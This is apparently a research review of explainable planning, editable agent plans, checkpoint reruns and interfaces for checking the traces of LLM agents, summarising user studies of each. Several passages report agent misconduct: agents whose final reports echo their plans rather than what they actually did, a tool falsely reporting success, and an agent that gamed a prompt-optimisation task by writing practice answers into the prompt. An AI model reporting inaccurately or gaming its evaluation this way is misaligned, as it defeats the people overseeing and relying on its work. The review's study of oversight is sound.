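Krarup and colleagues later tried to rule out useless answers in advance. When someone asks why Tom does not set up shelf 4, the ordinary method produces a 23-minute plan in which Tom sets up shelf 4 but nobody uses it. A stricter compilation requires the user's action to contribute to the goal. It marks the action's effects, passes the mark on to the effects of any action that depends on them, and accepts only plans in which a marked fact is part of the goal. The planner then returns a 29-minute plan in which Tom, on its way to shelf 6 with pallet 1, puts the pallet down on shelf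 4 and picks it up again. This plan is accepted because the mark reaches the goal, even though the detour could be left out without harm. To exclude such groups of unnecessary steps, the program would probably have to search through many combinations of them.

### When the planner finds nothing

This kind of dialogue only works if answers arrive quickly. Krarup and colleagues generated 840 random questions about 12 benchmark problems, which involved stacking crates in depots, running lifts and scheduling the crew of a space station. Most answers took about as long to produce as the original plan, and the median extra time was under four seconds for every problem. The planner could usually handle long series of questions too. On another set of 30 problems, it could still solve 20 after receiving twelve constraints in a row.

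The planner found no plan within the time limit for 86 of the 840 questions. The limit was three minutes for all but one problem. Questions that removed an action from the plan failed 25% of the time (30 of 120), compared with 8% for the other types together. These questions correspond to "why is this in the plan?", which people asked most. A failure may mean that the goal can't be reached without the action, which would be an excellent explanation of why it is there, or that the time limit was too short. Krarup and colleagues had already replaced the questions that were provably unanswerable, so the reason for these 86 failures is unknown.

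*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) addresses this problem for systems that mix discrete actions with continuous change, such as a car whose speed keeps changing between presses of the pedal. A web tool that Sarwar and colleagues first presented in 2024 restricts the model and plans again, as in the warehouse. It repeats this to look for alternatives that are shorter or have fewer steps, and lets the user switch between two planners. For questions that produce no plan, the thesis proposes a separate analysis that checks whether the system could reach the goal within a given bound. If it could not, the user knows that waiting longer will not produce a plan within that bound. The thesis also proposes splitting an unsolvable problem at waypoints that any solution would have to pass, to explain where it fails.

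Asking about a step can also lead to a better plan. On the harder benchmark problems, many of the random constraints improved the plan, in one case by about 85 units on a plan of 256. The planner had missed these solutions in its first search and found them once the constraint narrowed the options. A user who suspects that a step is a mistake may therefore be right, and asking about it is a way to fix it. This gives her more control, whether or not she understands the planner any better.

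### What the user studies found

For their second study, Krarup and colleagues recruited 20 volunteers, most of them engineers, software developers, students or academics. They gave them the warehouse plan and asked them to question it for as long as they found this useful. Ten people had the full interface. The other ten could ask the same questions and saw each new plan next to the original, but without the colours and the highlighted costs. The first group asked 5.1 questions on average and the second 3.7. On a five-point questionnaire about their satisfaction with the explanations, the median answer was 4 in the first group and 3 in the second. (The paper describes the scale as running from 1 for strong agreement to 5 for strong disagreement, but interprets the 4 as "somewhat agree", so the description is probably a slip.)

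Krarup and colleagues conclude that the method helps users understand plans better, but they measured only participants' satisfaction. Nobody had to predict what the robots would do or find a fault in a plan. Both groups received the alternative plans, so the difference between them reflects only the colours and costs. The reported p-value, about one in ten million, also looks too small. With the same t-statistic, a test on 20 people would give about 0.00003. The published figure fits a test on some 160 separate answers, but several answers from one person are not independent evidence.

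The volunteers' comments may be more useful than their ratings. They liked seeing how a change affected the plan, but several also wanted the logic behind it, and one asked for an explanation "in the format of a sentence". In the warehouse, that sentence would be "A robot carrying a pallet cannot set up a shelf."

Another approach, model reconciliation, aims to supply such sentences. It assumes that the user objects to a plan because her idea of the problem differs from the planner's. The explanation is the smallest set of corrections to her idea of the problem that makes the plan optimal under it too. Kumar and colleagues mention several interactive systems that explain plans, including RADAR-X, a decision-support interface that combines contrastive explanations with suggestions for the plan. They object that these systems give their explanations as text and that hardly anyone had studied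 how well users understand such explanations.

The VizXP framework draws each action as a box, with its preconditions entering at the top and its effects leaving at the bottom. Colour marks each connection that the user got wrong or left out. A second view shows objects moving between places, and designers can add a click that reveals the history of a fact. In a user study, people on average understood the explanations better from these drawings than from a text version. Shneiderman, however, had reported that flowcharts did not help programmers. One possible reason for the difference is that VizXP's colours mark the user's mistake, while a flowchart repeats what is already in the code. Because the study compared pictures with words, it does not show whether users learn more when they choose the step to ask about.

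Path-planning algorithms find a route across a map by growing a tree of possible paths. In *Algorithmic transparency in path planning*, Zou and Borst (2025) show users this tree at six levels of detail, which they tested on 40 people with no expertise in such algorithms. With more detail, people understood the algorithms more accurately and were more confident in their understanding. But some levels confused them, especially when the algorithm did something they did not expect. Algorithms that grow the tree from randomly sampled points may have been easier to follow than those that work through a fixed graph.

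Zou and Borst's display does not answer questions about a particular route. They argue that anyone who understands the process should naturally understand its result. This is plausible for a small map, but Yudkowsky points out that nobody could read Deep Blue's full search tree. Zou and Borst also describe work by Brandão and colleagues that answers "why not my route?" by calculating the smallest change to the map that would make the user's route the best one. For example, a user might learn that her route would be best if one particular road were clear. She can check that against what she knows about the road, whereas a cost difference gives her only a number.

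### What the answers depend on

All these answers are only as correct as the model. The two versions of the warehouse show how much a small detail can matter. In both, Tom ends up delivering pallet 2 by the same sequence of actions, but this adds 1.5 minutes to the original plan in the 2019 version and 3.5 minutes in the 2021 version. This is because Tom drives off as soon as it has started to scan a shelf in the earlier version, but stays until the shelf is ready in the later one. If real robots have to finish scanning, the earlier comparison greatly understates the delay caused by the user's idea. The validation program would not detect the error, because it checks plans against the model and not against the warehouse. Cashmore and colleagues state that they assume the model is correct.

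Even with a perfect model, the comparison depends on how well the planner searches. If the alternative comes out worse, the planner may have missed a better version of it. For hard problems, "your idea takes 20 minutes longer" describes only the best version of the idea that the planner could find in the time it had.

The user also has to think of an alternative worth testing. XAI-Plan's list helps her with single actions, but it doesn't cover questions like "Why does this take so long?", and many sensible objections likewise concern several actions or none in particular. Krarup and colleagues suggest that she can approach such a question through a series of smaller ones, but she has to guess which of those matter. Someone who knows the warehouse well can do this, but a newcomer, who needs the explanation more, may learn little from the alternatives she picks.

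Most agents built on language models have no model of this kind to restrict. Their plans are text, without a list of preconditions and effects that a program could search again. For the week in Portugal, an interface could ask the agent to write a second plan without the night in Coimbra and show the differences in the same four colours. The result would look much like the warehouse display, but unless another program checks both plans against real timetables and prices, the second plan may not work and the difference in cost is a guess.

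## Editing an agent's plan and rerunning it from a chosen step

Because a language model's plan is ordinary text, a user can edit it without learning a planning language. In a travel plan, for example, she can delete the night in Coimbra, move Porto to the start of the week, or add that she wants to travel by train. Researchers call it co-planning when a person and an agent write and revise a plan together, before or during its execution. Getting the agent to act on the changes is harder than making them.

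### How an edit reaches the agent

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source prototype from Microsoft Research in which several agents work as a team. One browses the web, one writes and runs code, and one handles files. A lead agent, the Orchestrator, writes the plan and assigns the work. The user is also part of the team, so the Orchestrator can ask her to do a step the agents can't, such as solving a CAPTCHA.

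Each step in a plan has a title, some details and the name of the agent responsible. One plan, for listing recent papers on computer-using agents in a spreadsheet file, had two steps. The browsing agent would search for the papers, and the coding agent would put their titles, authors, dates, abstracts and links into the file. Mozannar and colleagues could have made each plan a Python program, which would have allowed much more complex plans, but users would have found them harder to understand.

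An edit takes effect as follows:

1. The user changes the steps directly or types a request for a change.
2. The Orchestrator receives the modified plan, along with any comments, and generates an updated one.
3. The user reviews the update and can edit it again. Execution starts only when she accepts the plan.
4. During execution, the Orchestrator keeps count of the current step. In each round, it notes whether the step is complete, whether the plan needs to change, and which agent should do what next.
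5. It sends the instruction to that agent. If the plan needs to change, it writes a new one and asks the user to approve it.

A language model therefore interprets the user's edit at least twice, first when it updates the plan and again when it turns a step into an instruction. So Magentic-UI offers no guarantee like DirectGPT's, and an edit to the plan may not change what the agents do. If the user changes "find a hotel" to "find a hotel with a lift", the edit takes effect only if the Orchestrator mentions the lift in its instruction and the browsing agent looks for one.

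The system sometimes failed to follow users' changes to a plan. Mozannar and colleagues gave 12 people an hour with it, during which they ran three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes, and working out what a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten participants changed some part of a plan while it was running, with mixed success. One said of the system that "it seemed like it had a set idea of what it wanted to do". Four found that the agents followed plans faithfully, but three were disappointed that the system did not take up their changes.

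### What editing in advance can achieve

Mozannar and colleagues suggest four possible benefits of co-planning before the agent starts:

- **Resolving ambiguity.** The plan shows the user how the agent understood her request. Correcting a misunderstanding at this point costs much less than discovering it after an hour of work.
- **Using what the user knows.** An agent might plan to buy a laptop charger from Amazon when the user knows that only the manufacturer sells the official one. Her request was clear, but she knows a better way to carry it out.
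- **Using the user's planning ability.** In some fields, people still plan better than the agent does.
- **Easier oversight.** Someone who has approved the plan knows what to expect and can watch the agent less closely.

In the 12-person study, seven participants edited a plan before the agent ran it, usually to add personal preferences, which gives some support to the second benefit. The fourth benefit could easily become a drawback, because a user who relaxes after approving a plan will be slower to notice if the agent departs from it.

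The size of the steps also limits what an edit can do. In tests on three standard sets of web and research tasks, the median plan had two steps. Five participants complained that plans were wordy or put several ideas into one step. A user can rewrite part of such a step, but she can't delete half of it with a click or assign half of it to herself. She also needs some idea of what the agents can do to judge a plan. One participant admitted to being "quite lenient on the plans" because they lacked that knowledge.

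### Changing the plan while the agent works

Editing in advance also requires users to know what they want before seeing any results, and researchers exploring a new topic often don't. In *Cocoa*, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026) describe a document editor for scientists that mixes planning with execution. They modelled it on computational notebooks, in which programmers run code one block at a time and see each result beneath its block.

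In Cocoa, the user highlights a question in her project notes, and the agent proposes several plans. She picks one, which becomes a bulleted list in the document that she can edit like any other list. A switch beside each step assigns it to her or to the agent. She can run the steps one at a time or all at once, and the agent stops at any step assigned to her. Before building Cocoa, Feng and colleagues interviewed nine doctoral students, who wanted help finding papers but preferred to do the higher-level reasoning themselves. Cocoa's default assignments follow this preference.

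Changing one step can make later ones pointless. Suppose step 2 collects a few key papers and step 3 searches for similar ones. If the user changes step 2 to produce a list of prominent authors, step 3 no longer has any papers to start from. Cocoa detects this, removes the steps that follow the edit, and writes new ones. A similar feature in a travel planner could remove the train ticket from Coimbra after the user deletes the night there. Cocoa's plans contain no preconditions, so the system has to judge whether the remaining text still makes sense. Some users wanted to keep the old steps because their results could still be useful. Feng and colleagues suggest that future systems let a plan branch instead of overwriting it.

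Users can also edit a step's output. If a search returns twelve papers and two are irrelevant, the user can delete those two and add one the agent missed, and the next step works from the corrected list. This is often more dependable than rewriting the instruction, because an agent told to avoid irrelevant papers still has to decide which ones are irrelevant.

Some participants in Cocoa's lab study ran one step at a time so they could check the list of papers before the agent spent time and money summarising the wrong ones. Others let the agent run ahead while they read, since they could go back and change a step.

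### Returning to an earlier point

Four participants in the Magentic-UI study asked for a way to change a completed step and rerun the task from there. Doing this properly requires checkpoints, which are saved copies of the agents' state at particular moments. Epperson, Bansal and colleagues (2025) built checkpoints into AGDebugger, a tool for developers of agent teams, which they describe in *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*.

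The agents in such a team work by sending each other messages, and AGDebugger saves every agent's state before each new message is processed. When the developer edits an old message, the tool restores the agents to their states at that point, replaces the original message with the edited one and lets the agents continue. The first run remains available. A diagram shows each run as a column of small rectangles, one per message, with a mark where the new run splits off. The developer can also restart from a message without changing it.

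The restored state is only approximate. For the browsing agent, the tool saves the page's address and how far down the agent had scrolled, but not the state of programs running in the page or on the website's server. Epperson and colleagues consider this good enough because the agent looks at its surroundings again before it continues. However, restoring a checkpoint can't unsend an email or reverse a payment.

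Magentic-UI tries to prevent this problem by asking the user first. Its developers label every type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. The system asks before uploading a file, for example, but scrolls down a page without asking. A button click may be irreversible, so a separate language model judges whether each one needs approval.

*From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) presents VibeTrace, an interface for restarting coding agents from a chosen action. It shows the agent's trace, the record of its steps and actions, as a chain of symbols, with failed actions in red. The user selects an action, writes a correction and starts a new branch from that point. The old branch stays visible in grey.

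In one session, an agent had built a web app that suggests meals, but had chosen its colours and visual style without asking. The user wanted to keep the earlier discussion of the app's features, so he started a branch just before the agent began coding and told it to settle the design with him first. The agent then asked him several questions about style, and he liked the new version better. VibeTrace also turned his correction into a reusable instruction to agree on the design before building, and applied it automatically in a later project.

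### What people changed, and whether it worked

Epperson and colleagues tested AGDebugger on two questions that their agent team consistently got wrong. One was how many at-bats (turns at batting) the New York Yankee with the most walks in the 1977 season had that year. The other was which two birthplaces of American presidents lie farthest apart from west to east. The failed runs contained 71 and 90 messages. In a first study, six people looked for the errors and spent about 10 of their 15 minutes reading before they tried an edit.

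In the main study, eight other people each received one failed run, a list of its known errors, and 30 minutes to steer the agents to the right answer. They edited messages 24 times. The examples below come from the baseball task.

| Type of edit | Edits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Make the instruction more specific | 14 | Instead of asking for the player with the most walks, tell the browsing agent to sort the table by walks and read the first row |
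| Simplify the instruction | 5 | Ask only who the player is and leave the at-bats for later |
| Change the plan | 5 | Suggest looking for a Python library with baseball statistics instead of searching the web |

Only two of the eight participants got the agents to the right answer, and both had edited messages near the start of the run. One changed the plan to use code, and the other simplified an instruction so that the agents sorted a table first. Later edits may have had less effect because the model still had a long history of earlier messages in its context. One participant resorted to telling the agents in capital letters not to summarise the whole page.

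Participants still valued the ability to go back and edit, rating it 4.9 out of 5 on average. This may be a fair rating of AGDebugger as a tool for investigating errors, since they said it helped them understand what was going wrong. But a high rating is little evidence of control, because six of the eight never got the result they wanted.

Some failures came from participants not knowing how the agents worked. Participants gave the browsing agent instructions such as visiting three websites before replying, but its developers had designed it to do one thing per instruction. The message box didn't show this limit. A traditional program would usually have rejected the input with an error.

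A successful rerun is weak evidence that the edit helped, because a language model can respond differently to the same message each time. Epperson and colleagues suggest running an edit several times. The user would also need to rerun the original message for comparison, which AGDebugger's restart button allows. If the original message led to the right answer in one of ten runs and the edited message did in seven of ten, the edit probably helped.

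Measuring whether an agent followed its plan at all is harder. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, do so with records of 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents. They sort planned and executed actions into six types, such as reading, writing and running commands, and define the divergence between a plan P and a log of actions L as:

Div(P, L) = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|

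LCS is the length of the longest series of actions that appears in the same order in both the plan and the run, with gaps allowed, and |P| is the number of planned actions. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but instead reads the file, runs the tests, reads it again and edits it. At most two of the three planned actions appear in the right order, so the divergence is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. The measure detects that the tests came too early, but it would miss an edit to the wrong file because it compares only types of action.

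They found 535 sessions in which the agent had produced both a formal task list and plans in its running commentary. Average agreement between the two was only 0.275, on a scale from 0 (nothing shared) to 1 (a complete match). Agents typically wrote the task list early, in the terms of the user's request, and the commentary later, after reading the code. A user who edits the task list may therefore have little influence on the plans the agent makes as it works.

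The other finding is that the further an agent strayed from its plan, the more its final report tended to resemble the plan rather than what the agent had done. Someone who added a step and then finds it mentioned in the report would have to check the log to be sure that the agent carried it out.

### Evidence on control

Cocoa's lab study is the most direct test of whether an editable plan gives users more control. Sixteen researchers in computer science and related fields each worked on two open questions from their own projects, one using Cocoa and the other using a chat window beside an ordinary document. They had about 25 minutes with each interface. Both interfaces used the same agent, which ran on GPT-4o and could search millions of papers.

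Participants rated how easily they could steer the system at a median of 4 out of 5 with Cocoa and 3 with chat, and nobody rated Cocoa lower than chat. They found the two about equally easy to use, with medians of 4 for Cocoa and 4.5 for chat, and rated the usefulness of the results at a median of 3.5 for both. They spent 54% of the chat session just inspecting output, compared with 34% of the Cocoa session. They spent 15% of the Cocoa session correcting results or doing steps themselves, and 3% of the chat session asking the agent to correct something.

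Participants reported taking a more active part and feeling more in control, but did not rate the results as more useful. The chat window they used for comparison showed no editable plan, so some of Cocoa's advantage may have come from simply seeing a plan. Feng and colleagues suggest testing versions of Cocoa with one feature removed, such as running one step at a time, which would help separate these effects.

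Participants left most of the agent's proposals unchanged. Of the 86 steps they completed, they edited 28 and reassigned 15. They also added 12 and deleted 4. The plans may have been good, or participants may not have examined them closely. In the lab, most people gave every step to the agent, partly because they had little time and partly out of curiosity about what it would do.

Seven of the 16 then used Cocoa for a week on their own research. They kept more steps for themselves, including close reading, experiments and decisions about the direction of a project. One participant often kept the final step because it concerned the main new idea, which they did not trust the agent to handle. This suggests that people need time with an agent before they can divide work with it sensibly. However, the week had no comparison group, and people who liked Cocoa may have been more willing to continue.

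Mozannar and colleagues tested Magentic-UI with simulated users, played by a language model, on 162 questions from GAIA, a set of tasks that require browsing, reading files and writing code. Magentic-UI completed 30.3% of the tasks alone. It completed 42.6% with a simulated user running on a stronger model, and 51.9% with one that ran on the same model as the agents but had a human-written solution plan for each task.

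The simulated user could comment on the plan, help when the agents got stuck, and supply an answer if they had none, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the gain came from planning. In the version with solution plans, the agents asked for help in only 10% of tasks, but the simulated user supplied the final answer in 18%. Mozannar and colleagues call the gains a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because real people can step in whenever they like. That seems too optimistic, since real users rarely have a worked solution in front of them and also approve bad plans.

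*Plan-then-execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) separated planning from execution and found that user involvement during execution can significantly improve an agent's performance but imposes a high mental load, according to Feng and colleagues. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite a comparison of oversight strategies for agents that operate a computer, in which the choice of strategy affected how many problematic actions users were exposed to more than it affected their ability to correct them. Changing when an agent asks for approval could therefore reduce the number of problems users encounter without making them better at fixing those problems.

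The studies of VibeTrace provide less evidence about control than its title suggests. Yan and colleagues had 20 people answer questions about recorded traces, without steering an agent. They got 95% right with VibeTrace's diagrams and 76% with ordinary text logs, and took less than half as long with the diagrams. Eight experienced users of coding agents tried the full system and rated its usability 86 out of 100. The session with the meal app illustrates well what branching can do, but Yan and colleagues don't report how often a new branch produced a better result than the old one.

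They also tested whether lessons from corrections improve later work. On 20 software bugs, with five attempts at each, the agent's successes rose from 65 to 68 out of 100, which is within the normal variation between runs. The average cost fell by 15.5%, which may be the more useful result. No people took part. Whenever an automatic test showed that the agent had failed, the system sent the same general advice, to find the root cause and make a minimal fix. A person who knew what had gone wrong could probably have given better advice.

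### The dispute over plan modes

Many coding tools now have a plan mode, in which the agent studies the code and proposes a plan before it changes anything. Most seem to offer much less than Cocoa. *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* (Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin, 2026) describes Google's command-line version. The agent can read and search files but can modify only its own plans, and it can pause to ask the user questions. The user refines the plan through conversation. The announcement mentions no way to select a single step to edit or comment on.

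*Chopin* (Cieślak and Appleton, 2026) reports a similar situation in other tools. It describes a prototype of the same name from GitHub Next, GitHub's research group, that gives a whole team a shared space for planning with agents. Cieślak and Appleton say that command-line tools display the plan as fixed text, while desktop applications format it better but still don't let users edit it directly. Most then ask for a yes or no. Someone who disagrees with three points in a 3,000-word plan has to remember them all, type them into one chat box and hope that the agent deals with each. Exceptions include GitHub Copilot Workspace, which Mozannar and colleagues say has directly editable plans, and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, which has gained features for annotating text.

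Cieślak and Appleton consider planning the most important work left for people, because "everything else is downstream of it". Agents now write most of the code, and people can no longer redirect decisions once the agents start writing. Cieślak and Appleton therefore want each open question in a plan to be able to have its own thread, where people can ask for more research, argue with colleagues or try out several designs.

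In *Plan mode is dead*, Nadeem (2026) describes once holding much the same view and building a desktop application, Nuanced, around it. Users talked through an idea with the agent, answered its questions, and received a detailed specification to review and approve before any coding began. The product failed, and Nadeem now thinks it "conflated planning with a plan": thinking a problem through was valuable, but early users had little interest in the long document that resulted. The document was tiring to read, and a guided tour of the important parts only added more text. Models had also become better at making reasonable decisions on their own, so fewer decisions needed a person's attention.

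Nadeem distinguishes two purposes of a plan: giving the agent precise instructions, which better models increasingly make unnecessary, and helping people understand what they are building. Nadeem considers the second more important than ever but thinks a plan document does it badly, especially for someone running several agents at once. One failed product can't settle whether Nadeem is right, and Nadeem gives no figures on how people used it. Cieślak and Appleton likewise argue for their prototype without reporting a test of it.

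Despite their titles, all three want people to understand the decisions in a project and find long generated plans hard to work with. Nadeem's most specific criticism is that Nuanced made users finish thinking before they could start building, although the first result often changes what people want. Cocoa's users worked this way, revising later steps after seeing the results of earlier ones. Cocoa and VibeTrace also show that Cieślak and Appleton are too pessimistic about redirecting an agent once it has started, at least while its actions can still be undone.

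The argument from better models is strongest for technical decisions with a generally accepted answer and weaker for preferences, which were the usual reason for editing plans in the Magentic-UI study. A capable agent can choose a sensible way to store the meal app's recipes on its own, but it can't tell from the code which colours the user likes. It could still ask her about colours without making her read a plan.

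## Zooming in and out of the record of what an agent did

An agent that works unattended usually leaves a record much longer than its answer. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) went through 96 recorded runs of web agents and marked every step a person would need to see to check the answer. The runs averaged 12.3 steps, of which only 3.1 were needed. The rest included scrolling, retries, login walls and abandoned searches. Coding agents leave even longer records, with a median of 59 actions in the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied.

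### How a long trace becomes navigable

The most common solution is to group actions under summaries. Magentic-UI shows a line of text for each action and groups these lines under the steps of the plan. The user can collapse a step to a short summary and expand it again. Clicking an icon beside an action takes the user to the screenshot from that moment.

*AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) is a debugger for coding agents that shows each message between the agent's program, the language model and the tools as a single sentence. Clicking the sentence opens the full message. Another language model writes these sentences. Agents repeat much of the same prompt every round, so this model receives each message together with the previous one and summarises only what has changed. A separate panel lists the changes to the code as the agent makes them.

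A chronological list is less useful for showing what the agent decided against. *Atlas* (2026) describes a tree for long research runs, with the research goal at the root and one node for each of the agent's turns. Clicking a node opens a card that explains what the agent did and how this was supposed to advance the goal. Paths the agent postponed or ruled out remain visible, with a reason for each one it ruled out.

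HANSEL leaves out most of the trace. A language model selects the web pages the answer is based on, and the interface reopens them as live pages with the agent's filters and search terms in place. It highlights the evidence in red. If the agent searched for apartments in the wrong town, the user can correct the town on the page and see the new results. An answer the agent gave from memory has no pages, which makes the lack of evidence obvious.

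An interface can also organise the trace by the task's requirements, linking each requirement to the relevant actions, wherever they occurred in the run.

### An error that a summary hides

Suppose an agent takes 40 actions to price the week in Portugal, and the interface groups them under eight summaries of five actions each. The fifth summary reads "Found the cheapest room in Coimbra with free cancellation". The actions beneath it are:

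21. Open the booking site.
22. Search for Coimbra.
23. Set the date to 14 June.
24. Filter for free cancellation.
25. Sort by price and note the first room.

The trip is in May. The summary is true, since the agent did find the cheapest such room, but the room was for the wrong night. The summary gives the user no more reason to open this group than any other, and if she opens two groups at random, she has a one in four chance of seeing the error.

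The wrong date is in the full list, but it is on line 23 of 40 and the other lines are all fine. She could find it by reading just 13 lines, the eight summaries and the five actions in the right group, but she would need to know about the error already to choose that group. Adding dates to the summaries would expose this mistake, but not others the agent could have made, such as entering the wrong number of guests or misreading the currency. Summaries that included every detail that could be wrong would be about as long as the full list.

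In a view organised by requirements, one line would read "The room is free on 14 May" and link to a screenshot that shows June. The user could then compare the two dates. But the system also has to decide whether to tick that requirement, and it may tick it by mistake if it relies on the agent's account of its work.

### Three studies of people checking an agent's work

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how well people find such errors. Each of their three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

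The first study used Magentic-UI unmodified, with the pizza, tuna-recipe and aquarium-pass tasks described earlier. The Magentic-UI paper probably reports the same sessions. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems, the person and the agent together got the wrong result in 1 of 9 pizza attempts, 5 of 10 recipe attempts and 10 of 12 aquarium-pass attempts.

Most of the errors were small. In the failed pizza order, the trace listed three items as added to the cart and the participant believed it, but the browser had added only two. In most of the failed recipe searches, the agent did not scroll down to a section whose heading was already visible. The agent could not find the youth price for the passes in six attempts, so it estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none reached the correct answer.

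These counts combine the agent's mistakes with people's failure to catch or fix them, so they are not error-detection rates. But they fit how participants described their checking. Many said they looked mainly at the final answer, or examined the trace only if something seemed wrong. An estimated price looks just like a real one, so it gave them no reason to zoom in.

The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished run. Participants, eight of whom had also taken part in the first study, had to decide whether the agent's answer to a question was correct, or say that there was too little information to tell. Clicking part of a summary opened screenshots with the relevant passages highlighted, and the full trace stayed available beside them. The researchers prepared all the summaries and highlights by hand.

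| Design | What users could click | Faulty outputs judged correctly | Sound outputs judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | Boxes showing the agent's main actions in order | 39% | 92% | 6 min 31 s |
| Citation | Underlined names and actions in a short text justifying the answer | 52% | 83% | 6 min 30 s |
| Specification | A checklist of requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8 min 45 s |

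The percentages for faulty outputs correspond to 9, 12 and 15 of 23 judgements, so each design is only three judgements from the next. Each design also had its own three tasks, and the errors in some tasks may have been easier to find. The specification's advantage may come partly from people checking more. They took longest with it and consulted the full trace eight times, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citation design.

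### Why a reasonable process misled people

Participants who accepted a wrong answer most often explained that the process seemed reasonable. One wrote that they could have followed a similar process themselves. A reasonable process is good evidence that the agent chose a sensible approach, but weak evidence that it carried out each step correctly. The processes described in all eight summaries in the Portugal example would also seem reasonable.

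Looking at the process did help when a whole step was missing. One participant noticed that the agent had never checked whether the author of a review had a child, which the task required. A flowchart can expose a missing step because the reader expects to see a box for it, but a step the agent did badly still has a box that looks fine.

The screenshots also reassured people. One participant accepted a wrong answer because there was supporting evidence for every criterion they could think of. Others looked at only some of the screenshots when there were several. Another pointed out that citations lead the reader to the sources the agent used, although the web has many others. Participants particularly liked the list of assumptions because it showed where the agent could have chosen differently. One ranked the specification first because it showed what the agent could not find.

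### A better interface that made people too confident

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the specification to the Magentic-UI trace. Each requirement had a green tick if it was met, a yellow question mark if its status was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Icons beside the requirements and assumptions linked to the relevant screenshots, text or code. Selecting an icon, a highlighted phrase or a marked part of a screenshot also scrolled the other panels to match, much like brushing and linking. Users could open the original website with another click. The comparison interface had the same trace and screenshots, but its only links went from actions to screenshots.

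Twelve new participants each judged eight outputs, four with each interface. Half of the outputs were faulty. When participants recognised a faulty output, they took an average of 3 minutes 50 seconds with the new interface and 4 minutes 31 seconds with the old one (g = −0.65). The 95% confidence interval includes zero, so the time saving is uncertain. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new interface and 73% with the old one (g = 0.18), which the researchers do not consider a meaningful difference.

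The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 faulty outputs (54%) with each interface. They were more accurate with the new interface only because they raised no false alarms with it, compared with two with the old one.

The new interface did make people more confident in the errors they missed. When they accepted a wrong answer, their confidence averaged 4.82 on a seven-point scale with the new interface and 3.64 with the old one (g = 0.85). When they accepted a right answer, it averaged 4.71 with the new interface and 5.05 with the old one. Rechecking only the answers they felt unsure about would therefore have given people a reasonable chance of catching their mistakes with the old interface, but would have helped little with the new one.

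The green ticks may be partly responsible. The researchers added them by hand but followed the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent wrongly reported that it had met it. Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere.

### Finding a fact and finding a fault

Looking something up in a trace is much easier than noticing that something is wrong. Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) tested looking things up in *AgentGUI*, which shows running agents as workers at desks in a pixel-art office. At each desk, the user can switch between a feed of the agent's reasoning and actions, a timeline of how long each activity took, a console and a debugging log.

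Eight participants answered questions about two traces, one in AgentGUI and one in the standard viewer for the same agent. Each trace had 14 or 15 questions, covering topics such as which files the agent had produced and how it had spent its time. Participants averaged 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 seconds with the standard viewer. They answered 93% of questions correctly with AgentGUI and 80% with the standard viewer, although one score of 50% with the standard viewer accounts for part of that gap.

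Both interfaces contained the same categories of information, so the gains probably come from how AgentGUI organises it. The largest time savings were on questions about output files (74 seconds) and time spent (59 seconds). AgentGUI shows time spent in a chart, while users of the standard viewer had to work it out from message timestamps. But participants knew from the quiz questions where to look, unlike a reviewer who doesn't yet know what is wrong.

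In one of the traces, for example, an agent was supposed to improve the instructions that a model receives before answering medical questions. It broke the rules by writing the answers to the practice questions into the instructions. With those instructions, the model scored 100% on the practice questions and 42% on the real test. A participant could look up both scores correctly without wondering why they were so far apart.

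Some systems mark failures for the user. Participants in the study by Yan and colleagues answered questions that included locating errors, and VibeTrace's red marks may have helped them. *DiLLS* (2026) describes layered summaries of agent teams' work that highlight unsuccessful plans and actions, and users found more failures in a fixed time with these summaries. Seven participants used the top layer to compare the agents' plans with what the agents had done, which can reveal skipped steps. Colouring a command that returned an error is simple, but flagging a hotel search for the wrong month is much harder because the search runs without an error.

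AgentStepper's user study measured comprehension and fault-finding separately. Six people used the debugger and six read the ordinary logs. On 14 questions about what an agent had done, the groups scored 67% and 64%. On two tasks that involved finding a bug in an agent's program, the debugger group succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and the other group in 2 of 12. (The debugger group had only 10 attempts because the researchers excluded one person who already knew the agents.)

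In one of these tasks, a tool reported success although its change had never reached the code. A summary of that message would have repeated the false report, but the panel of code changes made the bug easier to find because it showed, independently of the message, that nothing had changed. Hutter and Pradel report statistically significant differences for both bugs. That seems too strong, because the result for each bug was three of five people with the debugger against one of six without it, and chance alone would favour the debugger at least that much about one time in five.

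### Checking an answer by redoing the task

The test of HANSEL produced much the same pattern as the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues. Fourteen people, recruited at a university, checked eight answers from web agents, four of them wrong, and corrected any they thought were wrong. Those who reached the right answer took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 seconds with an ordinary chat interface that had source links. Both interfaces included the full trace. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants submitted the right one in 68% of trials with HANSEL (19 of 28) and 61% with the chat interface (17 of 28). The overall difference in accuracy was not statistically significant, but average confidence was higher with HANSEL, at 6.05 out of 7 compared with 4.82.

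Session recordings suggest why accuracy was already fairly good with the chat interface. Participants often opened a browser and repeated the agent's searches and filters, and some went straight to the browser without relying on the agent's answer. With HANSEL, they completed half of their successful checks without leaving the interface. This saved time, but they had to rely on the pages HANSEL had selected, and its language model missed about 14% of the pages that human annotators considered evidence. Zhang and colleagues observed that some people checked only whether the agent had taken the expected actions, not whether those actions were correct.

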